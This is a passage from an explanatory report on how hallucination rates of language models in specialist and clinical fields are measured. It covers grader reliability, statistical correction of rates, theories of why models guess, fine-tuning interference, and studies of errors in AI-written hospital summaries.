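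The table also shows that the two pharmacists marked 20 answers wrong between them but agreed on only five. The hallucination rate would be 12% based on A's marks and 13% based on B's, so the rates would look consistent even though the pharmacists mostly objected to different answers.

Kappa depends on how common errors are. If about half the answers were wrong and the pharmacists still agreed on 85% of all answers, kappa would be about 0.70. A low kappa is therefore weaker evidence of careless marking when few answers are wrong than when many are, and researchers should publish the whole table alongside kappa.

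One way to improve agreement is to replace a general verdict with specific criteria. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *HealthBench*, a set of 5,000 health conversations. They had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria, such as whether a response tells the user to seek emergency care. A grader judges the response separately on each criterion that applies. An omission therefore lowers the score if a physician wrote a criterion for it.

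Physicians still disagreed about whether responses met the criteria. To compare a model grader with them, the OpenAI team took 34 criteria that apply to many conversations and had several physicians mark the same responses. It then measured how well each physician's marks matched the other physicians' marks, and how well GPT-4.1's marks matched the physicians'. It used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that both verdicts count equally. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 overall and did better than the average physician in five of seven themes.

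This supports using GPT-4.1 in place of one more physician for criteria of this kind. It does not show that the marks are accurate, because the grader was measured against physicians who did not always agree with each other. If most of them overlooked a dangerous interaction, a grader that also overlooked it would score well.

### Language models as graders

Most large benchmarks use a language model as the grader because people are slow and expensive. How hard the grading is depends on what the grader is given. The o3-mini model that grades HLE is given the question, the tested model's response and the answer from the key, and is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This makes the marking consistent, but the grader will follow a wrong key even if it could have spotted the mistake.

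Matching an answer to a key is fairly easy, but the marks can depend on the rules for borderline answers. Scale Labs warns that a different grader or prompt could mark these answers differently, for example by requiring more or less precision in a number. A grader that treats 24.8 and 25 as the same will report fewer errors than one that does not.

A grader without an answer key has to know the subject. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested this by showing graders two answers to a difficult question, one right and one wrong. GPT-4o with a plain prompt did no better than guessing. Newer models are far stronger, but a grader still tends to accept a mistake it would have made itself.

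Model graders also have biases that have little to do with accuracy. When they compare two answers, the order can change the verdict. They tend to rate longer answers higher, and some do the same for their own answers or those of related models. Running each comparison twice, with the order swapped, exposes the effect of order but doesn't address the other biases.

The grading method can matter more than the choice of grader. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used model judges to predict how well newer models would perform. Replacing the judge with another strong model changed the squared prediction error on a task by a median of 0.30. The median gap in error between comparing answers in pairs and scoring each answer separately was 0.78, with pairs giving the lower error. All the judges were among the strongest models of their period, so the result does not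 show that a weak judge would be good enough. Pairwise comparison shows only which answer is better, so it can't produce an error rate by itself.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If researchers know how often a grader is wrong, they can correct the measured rate. They need two numbers, which they can estimate by having specialists check a sample of the grader's verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The observed rate includes the hallucinations it catches and the sound answers it wrongly flags:

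Observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists use when a medical test is imperfect:

True rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 30% of answers as hallucinated. The corrected hallucination rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75, or about 27%. Of every 100 answers, the grader correctly flags about 23, wrongly flags about 7, and misses 4 hallucinations. The correction is small because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out.

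The same grader is much less useful at lower rates. If it flags 12% of answers, the corrected rate is 2.7%, because most flags are false alarms. If its specificity were 0.92 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate would be 5.2%, almost twice as high. If it flagged only 8%, the formula would give a negative rate, which would mean that at least one input was wrong or that chance had affected the sample.

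The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample used to estimate the grader's error rates. If specialists had checked 100 sound answers and the grader had passed 90, the true specificity could plausibly be between about 0.84 and 0.96. For an observed rate of 30%, the corrected rate would then range from 20% to 32%. An overall agreement rate, such as the 88% for HALLUHARD's judge on content, isn't enough for this calculation.

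A grader may also be more accurate for some models than for others. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 10% of answers, and a grader flags 85% of the hallucinated answers from each but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers from one and 10% from the other. It will report hallucination rates of 13% and 17.5%. Researchers comparing models therefore need to check a sample of the grader's verdicts for each model.

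The formula also corrects for errors in the answer key. In the example at the start of this section, marking against the key catches every wrong answer (a sensitivity of 1) and passes 95% of right ones. With the measured error rate of 7.85%, the formula gives (0.0785 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.95 = 3%, the model's true error rate. The correction works only if the specialists who check the sample work out the answers themselves, because marking from the same key would reproduce its mistakes.

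### Questions that a field has not settled

All these corrections depend on there being a right answer, and for some questions that answer changes. Around 2000, American paediatricians advised parents of high-risk infants not to feed them peanuts until age three. They withdrew this advice in 2008. A trial published in 2015 found that eating peanut early greatly reduced the risk of allergy, and new guidelines recommended it. A grader using a 2005 key would mark today's advice wrong. The remedy is to put a date in the question, such as "under the guidelines in force in 2026", and to review the key whenever the guidelines change.

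Writing an answer key is harder when experts currently disagree. Astronomers who measure the universe's rate of expansion from the early universe's afterglow get about 67 kilometres per second per megaparsec, while many who use exploding stars get about 73. If the key listed only 67, a well-informed answer of 73 would be marked as a hallucination. Accepting both would give full marks to a model that stated either number as settled fact. The best answer reports both values and the dispute, but a test that allows only one short answer cannot reward it.

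Norman and colleagues argue that reference answers should leave a field's unsettled questions open. Before any tests, a doctor often has several possible diagnoses, and a key that names only one implies more certainty than the doctor has. Written criteria can handle this better than a single answer, for example by giving one point for naming the leading possibilities and another for saying which test would distinguish them. Physicians would have to agree on those criteria, which may be possible even when they disagree about the diagnosis.

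Benchmark builders often remove disputed questions, which makes the error rate easier to interpret but limits it to settled knowledge. Zhai and colleagues instead published their 689 uncertain questions separately, labelling each with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. The repair stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so some questions in engineering and the humanities are in the set because the team had no reliable way to judge them, not because they are open questions in their field. If the labels separated questions that specialists dispute from those the team could not check, researchers could use the disputed ones to test whether a model tells its user about the disagreement.

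## Why models give plausible wrong answers to specialist questions

Kalai and colleagues set out the most developed explanation of why models give plausible wrong answers in 2025, and revised it for *Nature* in 2026. They argue that pretraining makes some plausible falsehoods unavoidable, and that accuracy scores then give developers a reason to leave them in. A mathematical proof supports the first claim, but the second is an argument about incentives and has less evidence behind it.

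### Why fitting text produces errors

Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of text, or how often each possible passage occurs. A model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know" or by only repeating passages from an error-free training set, but it would fit real text poorly, because real text contains far more than "I don't know" and many passages that aren't in the training set. A perfect fit would also be free of errors, but it would take an impractical amount of text. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask what a model gets wrong when its fit is good but imperfect.

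They compare writing valid text with the easier task of recognizing it. In their imagined test, half the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. It marks a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above a threshold, and as an error otherwise. A calibrated model that does badly on the test must also write errors, as Kalai and colleagues prove:

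err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that the model marks wrongly in the test. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible errors. The threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) measures calibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up.

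If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, nothing in the text favors any date, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model classifies them all as errors, including the true one. If real text about this person always gives the date, the true date makes up half the test, and misclassifying it makes err_iiv 1/2. There are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The lower bound on the model's error rate is then 99.5%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

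The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the model's mistakes in the test are valid statements that it gives a low probability. A calibrated model gives below-threshold statements the same total probability they have in real text. At most |V|/|E| of that goes to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

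Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that adjustment. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear only once

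A large model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose subject appears only once.

Suppose the training text contains ten statements of birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of someone the text mentions only once. The singleton rate is therefore two in ten, or 20%. Kalai and colleagues use an estimator in their proof, going back to Alan Turing, that treats this rate as roughly the chance that the next birthday statement will be about somebody new. The training text has no information about that person, so any date the model gives will be wrong 364 times in 365. A pretrained model should therefore get at least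 about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors are mostly about people who never appeared in the text. The people who appeared once are used only to estimate how often such people come up.

Ten statements are far too few for the actual theorem, which subtracts a correction for chance:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is 18.0% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for a million. For ten thousand, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so the estimate is nearly exact in this setting.

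The same reasoning applies to specialist constants. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of measured material properties, each to three significant figures, and 30% of them appear only once. If the values followed no pattern, a pretrained model would get at least 28% of them wrong. The boiling point of water appears so often that the theorem sets no minimum error rate for it.

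Real constants do follow patterns, though. A model that has read about many steels can estimate the density of a new one, so the bound applies only to the digits that the pattern doesn't determine. Those digits can still matter, and a user can't tell from a fluent answer which ones the model guessed. If the density is 7.85 grams per cubic centimetre, for example, the model may have inferred the 7.8 and guessed the 5.

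Rarity also does not explain some invented details. Researchers list their papers on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so most titles should appear many times in the training text, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores exact titles less reliably than a database does, in which case the errors would come from the model rather than from gaps in the training text.

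### Why later training leaves the guesses in

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it lacks a fact. However, under accuracy scoring, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than declining. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, model designs and methods, so they will tend to select models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues have not shown that changing the scoring changes the models that developers release. In their experiment with the consistency check, a method that removes errors scored worse under accuracy scoring but better when the questions stated the scoring rule. The experiment did not test how developers respond to these scores. Some evidence also suggests that developers don't always favor the more accurate model. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more SimpleQA questions than o4-mini and so had lower accuracy, but OpenAI still released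 it. Benchmark designers are only partly responsible, because developers choose which scores to train for. Those developers include OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked.

### What the theory leaves out

The bound applies to pretrained models, which decline to answer about as often as their training text does. Kalai and colleagues say that adding many examples of "I don't know" to that text wouldn't solve the problem, because their proof already allows for such examples. Post-training can escape the bound by making δ, the calibration error, large. In their terms, a model that makes no errors has to be poorly calibrated. The theorem therefore explains where falsehoods come from, but it doesn't give the error rate of a finished chatbot.

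The theory also explains little about faulty reasoning. The friction formula f = 64/Re, which ruined the pump calculation, is in many textbooks, so its singleton rate is close to zero and the second theorem doesn't account for the error. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors of this kind to a "poor model". Their example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of", which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences are about women and half about men, it will be wrong at least half the time. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a modern model, so the theory can describe a reasoning error as a poor fit but can't predict how often it will occur.

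"Why Language Models Hallucinate" lists other causes without estimating how much each contributes. A model can repeat errors from its training text, or meet a question unlike anything in it. For example, a model may answer wrongly when asked whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

Search changes the problem more, because a fact that appears once on the web is nearly impossible to learn in pretraining but may be easy to look up. On HALLUHARD, search halved the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues reply that accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing, and that search may not correct a counting error. Both points are true, but they apply to fewer questions than the original argument did.

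### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no language model can be free of hallucination, however large it is. Their most general proof uses a method called diagonalization. They start with any list of models that a program could generate, and number the models and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

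This proof has little bearing on real questions. Its correct answers are defined to contradict the models, but the melting point of tungsten doesn't depend on what any model answers. Those correct answers are also computable, so some program answers every question correctly, and the proof shows only that this program isn't on the list. Finally, the proof counts any response other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

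Mohsin and colleagues add that every model fails on infinitely many questions, but their printed proof contains a slip. The proof chooses which model to contradict at question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. Choosing the models in an order that keeps returning to each one (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on) would fix the proof.

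Another of their proofs is closer to specialist work, since software developers do ask whether a loop will end. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A model that has to answer yes or no will therefore be wrong infinitely often. But it need never be wrong if it may decline to answer, since it could run the code for an hour, answer "yes" if the code stops, and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

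Mohsin and colleagues are more convincing about storage. A model of fixed size can't hold an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and the number of examples it needs to learn them grows faster than the number of facts. This fits with the birthday argument.

In OpenAI's announcement of their paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Their paper describes a system made of a database and a calculator that never hallucinates, because it answers questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8 and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

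The two groups mainly disagree about whether declining to answer is a failure. Mohsin and colleagues write that a refusal "reveals incompleteness", while Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid response. Kalai and colleagues have the better case, since a specialist who admits not knowing a value hasn't stated a falsehood. But the database is not a very useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. Hallucination is avoidable, but a model that avoids it completely may have to decline many questions it could have answered correctly.

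### Specialist subjects or rare facts

Models could do badly on specialist questions because of the subject or because the facts are rare. Fan and colleagues tried to separate the two with 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research papers and science, in sets of 50. For art and for research papers, they used the same question templates with one set of real but niche items and one set of items they had made up. The real items were works that little-known artists had shown in local galleries, and papers with fewer than 50 citations. In the other three subjects, the questions were about extremely obscure or made-up facts.

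The models did not hallucinate clearly more in one subject than in another. In both art and research, however, they hallucinated more on the niche items and declined more often on the fabricated ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a made-up title is easier to recognize as unknown because it leaves no trace in the training text, while a niche paper leaves a few traces, enough to prompt a guess but not enough to make it reliable. They call this a "dangerous middle zone".

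Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

The experiment suggests that rarity matters more than subject, but it is small. With 50 questions, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so moderate differences between subjects could have been missed. None of the questions was about a well-known specialist fact, and citation counts only roughly indicate how often a paper appears in training text. The experiment also tested only recall, whereas the physics errors that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated in all four attempts mostly involved familiar principles rather than rare facts.

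GPT-5.2 declined to answer substantially more often with reasoning than without it, especially on niche items, while DeepSeek's models declined less often with reasoning.

### Whether training on scientific text helps

If rare facts are the problem, training a model on more scientific text might help. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, using a benchmark called SciFactCheck. They compared seven models tuned on scientific text with the general models they were made from. They also tested some older base models and two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar, for a total of 18 models.

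The benchmark has 2,500 prompts, one for each of 500 concepts in each of five fields: engineering; life sciences; physical sciences and mathematics; social and behavioural sciences; and arts and humanities. The arts and humanities concepts came from an online encyclopedia of philosophy, and the rest came from survey papers with more than 100 citations. Each model had to write a 200-word paragraph about the concept without naming any study or author. In response to a second prompt, it had to give references to support the paragraph.

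Abu Ahmad and colleagues looked for three types of error:

- An unverifiable claim has no support in a trustworthy source. One program checked claims against the full text of the survey paper, using a version of FActScore. VeriScore checked them against web pages, for eight of the models only.
- An overclaim exaggerates how certain or general a finding is. No automatic measure of this existed, so the researchers scored how certain the wording sounds, from 1 to 6. They also recorded the average log probability that the model gave to its own words.
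- An attribution error is a reference that does not exist.

CiteVal scores the references in a response. A program looks up each reference in Crossref by DOI or title and accepts it if the title is at least a 90% match. If v of a response's n references pass, precision is v/n and recall is v/M, capped at 1, where M is the median number of references per response, which was 5. The CiteVal score is the harmonic mean of the two, as in F1@K. A response with eight references, four of them real, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.8 and a CiteVal score of 0.62. The score doesn't measure whether a paper supports the paragraph, and a reference can pass with the wrong authors or date.

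The table gives average scores, with the general model first and the science-tuned model second. Higher scores are better, except for wording, where a higher score means more assertive wording.

| Models | Support in survey | Support on web | Certainty of wording | CiteVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.604 → 0.629 | 4.79 → 4.79 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM1.5 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.594 → 0.549 | 4.78 → 4.75 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
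| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM1.5 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | not tested | 4.81 → 4.79 | 0.32 → 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | not tested | 4.85 → 4.91 | 0.27 → 0.16 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | not tested | 4.83 → 4.85 | 0.37 → 0.23 |
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | not tested | 4.77 → 4.82 | 0.06 → 0.01 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.662 → 0.653 | 4.79 → 4.80 | 0.30 → 0.18 |

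As a group, the science-tuned models had lower scores on the three factual measures, by 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations, and more assertive wording, by 0.15. These differences were small but statistically significant. CiteVal fell in all seven pairs. Support in the survey paper fell in five pairs and barely changed in the two SciTulu pairs. Support on the web rose for OpenScholar, whose developers built it to work with retrieved papers.

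Abu Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that science-tuned models are less confident internally but sound more certain. This is true of the group averages, but only two of the seven pairs of science-tuned and general models, S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B, clearly showed both changes. In the three pairs with more than 8 billion weights, the science-tuned model gave its own words a higher probability than the general model did. Assertive wording also isn't an error if the claim is true.

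Part of the fall in CiteVal scores comes from models giving fewer references rather than inventing more. SciTulu 70B gave 2.1 references per response, compared with 5.1 for its base model. The program could extract no references from S1-Base 32B's responses to 304 of the 2,500 prompts, compared with 3 prompts for its base model. A response with no references appears to score 0, the same as one whose references are all invented, so a model gains nothing by declining to give any. SciLitLLM 7B's web score is also lower partly because it made fewer claims per paragraph, 14.4 compared with its base model's 17.1, and VeriScore rises with the number of supported claims, up to 19.

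### How people judged the SciFactCheck scores

The human pilot gives more reason to doubt the scores for unverifiable claims. Two people in each field, all with at least a bachelor's degree in it, judged 958 claims by GPT-4o-mini and Sonar. They first decided whether a claim was worth checking scientifically, then whether the evidence supported it. They agreed on 77% of the first decisions and 72% of the second, with kappas of 0.29 and 0.30. For the second decision, kappa was 0.57 in life sciences but only 0.06 in arts and humanities.

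Both annotators thought it worth checking that micropores are less than 2 nanometres across. They disagreed about a claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings for implants, with no mention of what the coatings are superior to.

The check against survey papers agreed with the human judgments on 61% of claims, with a kappa of 0.05, barely better than chance. This is the only factual check of the paragraphs that covers all seven pairs. VeriScore did better, with 69% agreement and a kappa of 0.27, but the annotators had mainly used the web excerpts that VeriScore retrieved. Not all of those excerpts came from good sources, and in arts and humanities Facebook supplied more of the evidence than any other site.

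The reference check was much more accurate. One annotator per field checked a total of 115 references from SciTulu 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by hand, and the program's verdict was right for 90%. Only six of the references included a DOI, and all six DOIs were wrong. Of the references that existed, 25 were relevant to the concept and ten, all in arts and humanities, were not.

The strongest finding is that these science-tuned models gave fewer verifiable references than their base models. The evidence that they also made more false claims is weaker. Most of the models are small, and some are based on Llama 2, from 2023, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. The developers used different texts and training methods, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two. Some of the models were also built for other tasks. SciTulu, for example, was trained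 to better follow instructions about scientific papers, but the benchmark tested how well it wrote from memory.

### How new facts displace old ones

Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have overwritten knowledge the models already had, though they did not test this. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on simple facts in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

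Researchers first sorted facts by asking the model about each one 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. A fact was known if the model always got it right and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts outside the training set. In the main experiment, which used the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, test accuracy reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the unknown facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself.

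Teaching a language model new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew, and there are three possible explanations. The model might run out of room to store facts, it might learn to answer whether or not it knows, or the new facts might interfere with similar old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by teaching a model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Learning a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names were realistic, and by no more than 4 points when they were codes. This difference fits interference, because a shortage of room should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both cases.

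Partly realistic names fell in between. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the made-up and real places before fine-tuning.

| Made-up place names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
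| Name with one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence of interference, but weaker evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches models to guess. The model had known all the test facts, so the experiment measured forgetting and could not have detected an increase in guessing at unknown facts. Both effects could occur together.

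Kaplan and colleagues also tested two remedies. The simpler one updates only the attention layers, which relate words to one another, and freezes the rest of the model. The model still learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on the test facts, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. This remedy suits a developer who wants to change a model's style without adding knowledge.

A developer who wants to add knowledge to a model can limit the resulting fall in accuracy with self-distillation. The developer saves a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then penalizes the model in later training for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. This reduced the fall from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without self-distillation. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, the fall shrank from 7.4 points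 to 1.7.

In Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical account, forgetting increases with the number of new facts and their overlap with old ones, and decreases with how well the model had learned the old ones. If this carries over to specialist fields, a model would first forget the niche facts it had barely learned. The risk would be greatest where names are similar, as with the KRAS G12C and G12D mutations. The experiments covered neither case, because the researchers tested only general facts that the model had learned well.

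## Which errors do harm and whether readers catch them

A doctor who confuses KRAS G12C with G12D because of a model's answer may choose a drug that won't work. A wrong page number in the same answer would only waste a few minutes. An error rate counts these errors equally, so it is a poor measure of harm. Harm depends on how often errors occur, how severe they are and how likely a reader is to notice them before acting.

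Suppose a hospital tests two programs that summarize patients' records, each on 100 patients. Program A repeats paragraphs and garbles the names of clinics. It makes 40 errors, four of which could change a patient's treatment. The doctors have learned to distrust it, and they catch three of those four. Program B writes smoothly and makes only ten errors, but six of them could change a patient's treatment, such as "no penicillin allergy" in the summary of a patient who is allergic to it. These six errors read like the sentences around them, and the doctors catch two.

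| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 summaries | 40 | 10 |
| Errors that could change treatment | 4 | 6 |
| Serious errors that doctors catch | 3 | 2 |
| Serious errors left in the record | 1 | 4 |

Program B makes a quarter as many errors as Program A but leaves four times as many serious ones in the record. Doctors would have to catch five of B's six serious errors for B to be as safe as A.

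In failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method, engineers rate each possible fault for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings. Few studies of language models assess errors this fully. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. It also gives reported hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%.

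### How doctors grade severity

The 1.47% comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which doctors graded the errors in consultation notes written by a June 2023 version of GPT-4. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes. They ran 18 experiments with different instructions and methods, each using 25 transcripts, mostly of mock primary care consultations, and produced 450 notes in all.

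Two doctors from a pool of 50 reviewed each note. They compared every sentence in the note with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They also checked the transcript against the note and marked any clinically relevant sentence missing from the note as an omission. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and otherwise minor. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

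| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasize that hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major errors. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of all major errors (286 of 370). A hospital that checked only for invented content would have missed most of the errors that could affect treatment.

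Of the 191 hallucinations, 56 were negations, meaning denials of something relevant that had come up in the consultation. The researchers consider these the most worrying kind. Most were in the plan, which sets out next steps for colleagues and patients. A reader who wasn't at the consultation may be unable to tell which version is true.

The team then graded the major errors for risk, using a method from the certification of medical devices. The method combines how often an error occurs with the worst harm it could cause, rated on a five-level scale from a brief, minor injury to one patient to the deaths of several. The grades don't account for the chance that a doctor would notice the error and correct it.

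Counting errors by type and severity also changes which version of a program looks best. One set of instructions produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes. Another produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The second is probably safer, although the first would rank higher if only hallucinations were counted. Both results may overstate performance, because the researchers refined their instructions on the same transcripts they used for testing.

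Errors can also be common but mostly mild. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) covers summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained hallucinations, 47% omitted something clinically relevant and only 33% had no errors at all. The errors' mean potential harm was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three scored 4, "potential for permanent harm", or higher. The low average does not show these three errors, but that many in 100 visits would still matter to a department that sees thousands of patients a month.

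The 42% is a share of summaries, while Asgari's 1.47% is a share of sentences, so the two can't be compared directly. If each of Asgari's 191 hallucinated sentences had been in a different note, 42% of the notes in that study would have contained one.

### A summarizer in seven hospitals

Bodanki and colleagues studied Epic IP Insights, a tool that a seven-hospital group already uses to summarize patient records inside its record system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the figures from their preprint. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. The researchers built a program to split the summaries into atomic claims and detect hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgments on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671. The program flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven of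 the 60 in an average summary.

On the five test summaries, the program agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims, which leaves nine disagreements. If all nine were false alarms and the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate would be about 9%. If they were all missed hallucinations, it would be about 15%. Five summaries are too few to settle which is closer. The rate also doesn't distinguish a wrong date from a wrong drug.

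The rate doesn't cover omissions either, and the tool used on average only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Hospital notes often repeat each other, so this doesn't mean that 94% of the relevant information was missing, but it does make measuring omissions more urgent. Missing details were also the main concern in a separate study of 384 hospital discharges, covered by epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

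When the tool regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Both versions could be accurate but include different facts, so two doctors could read different accounts of the same patient.

In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the tool's output with little verification. Yesil Science presents this as a sign of distrust, but the summaries had about seven flagged claims each, so it could equally be a sign of too much trust.

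### What doctors notice

Hospitals usually rely on the doctor who signs a record to catch such errors. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomized trial that tested this in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers compared 59 discharge documents made from ordinary templates with 58 that a model had drafted and a clinician had reviewed.

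| Error in the model's drafts | Found in drafts | Removed by clinicians | Left in final records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

Unsupported additions and wrongly expanded abbreviations were equally common in the drafts, but four times as many wrong expansions went uncorrected. Someone who has just treated the child would probably notice an unsupported addition, but may miss a wrong expansion because it appears where they expect words. "Boundary Value Problem" appeared in a similar place in the answer about rotor noise.

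Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so counting edits alone would have made the checking look thorough. However, reviewers rated none of the 117 final records as having a seriously consequential discrepancy, and families understood the two kinds of document equally well. Most of the surviving errors were therefore not dangerous. But the model wrote only 58 drafts, so the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%.

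Light editing can be a sign that readers are missing errors. At NYU Langone Health in New York, residents edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Yet senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. This may reflect automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) notes that the residents also worked under time pressure. That is realistic, but it makes it hard to tell whether they missed errors because they trusted the AI or because they were rushed.

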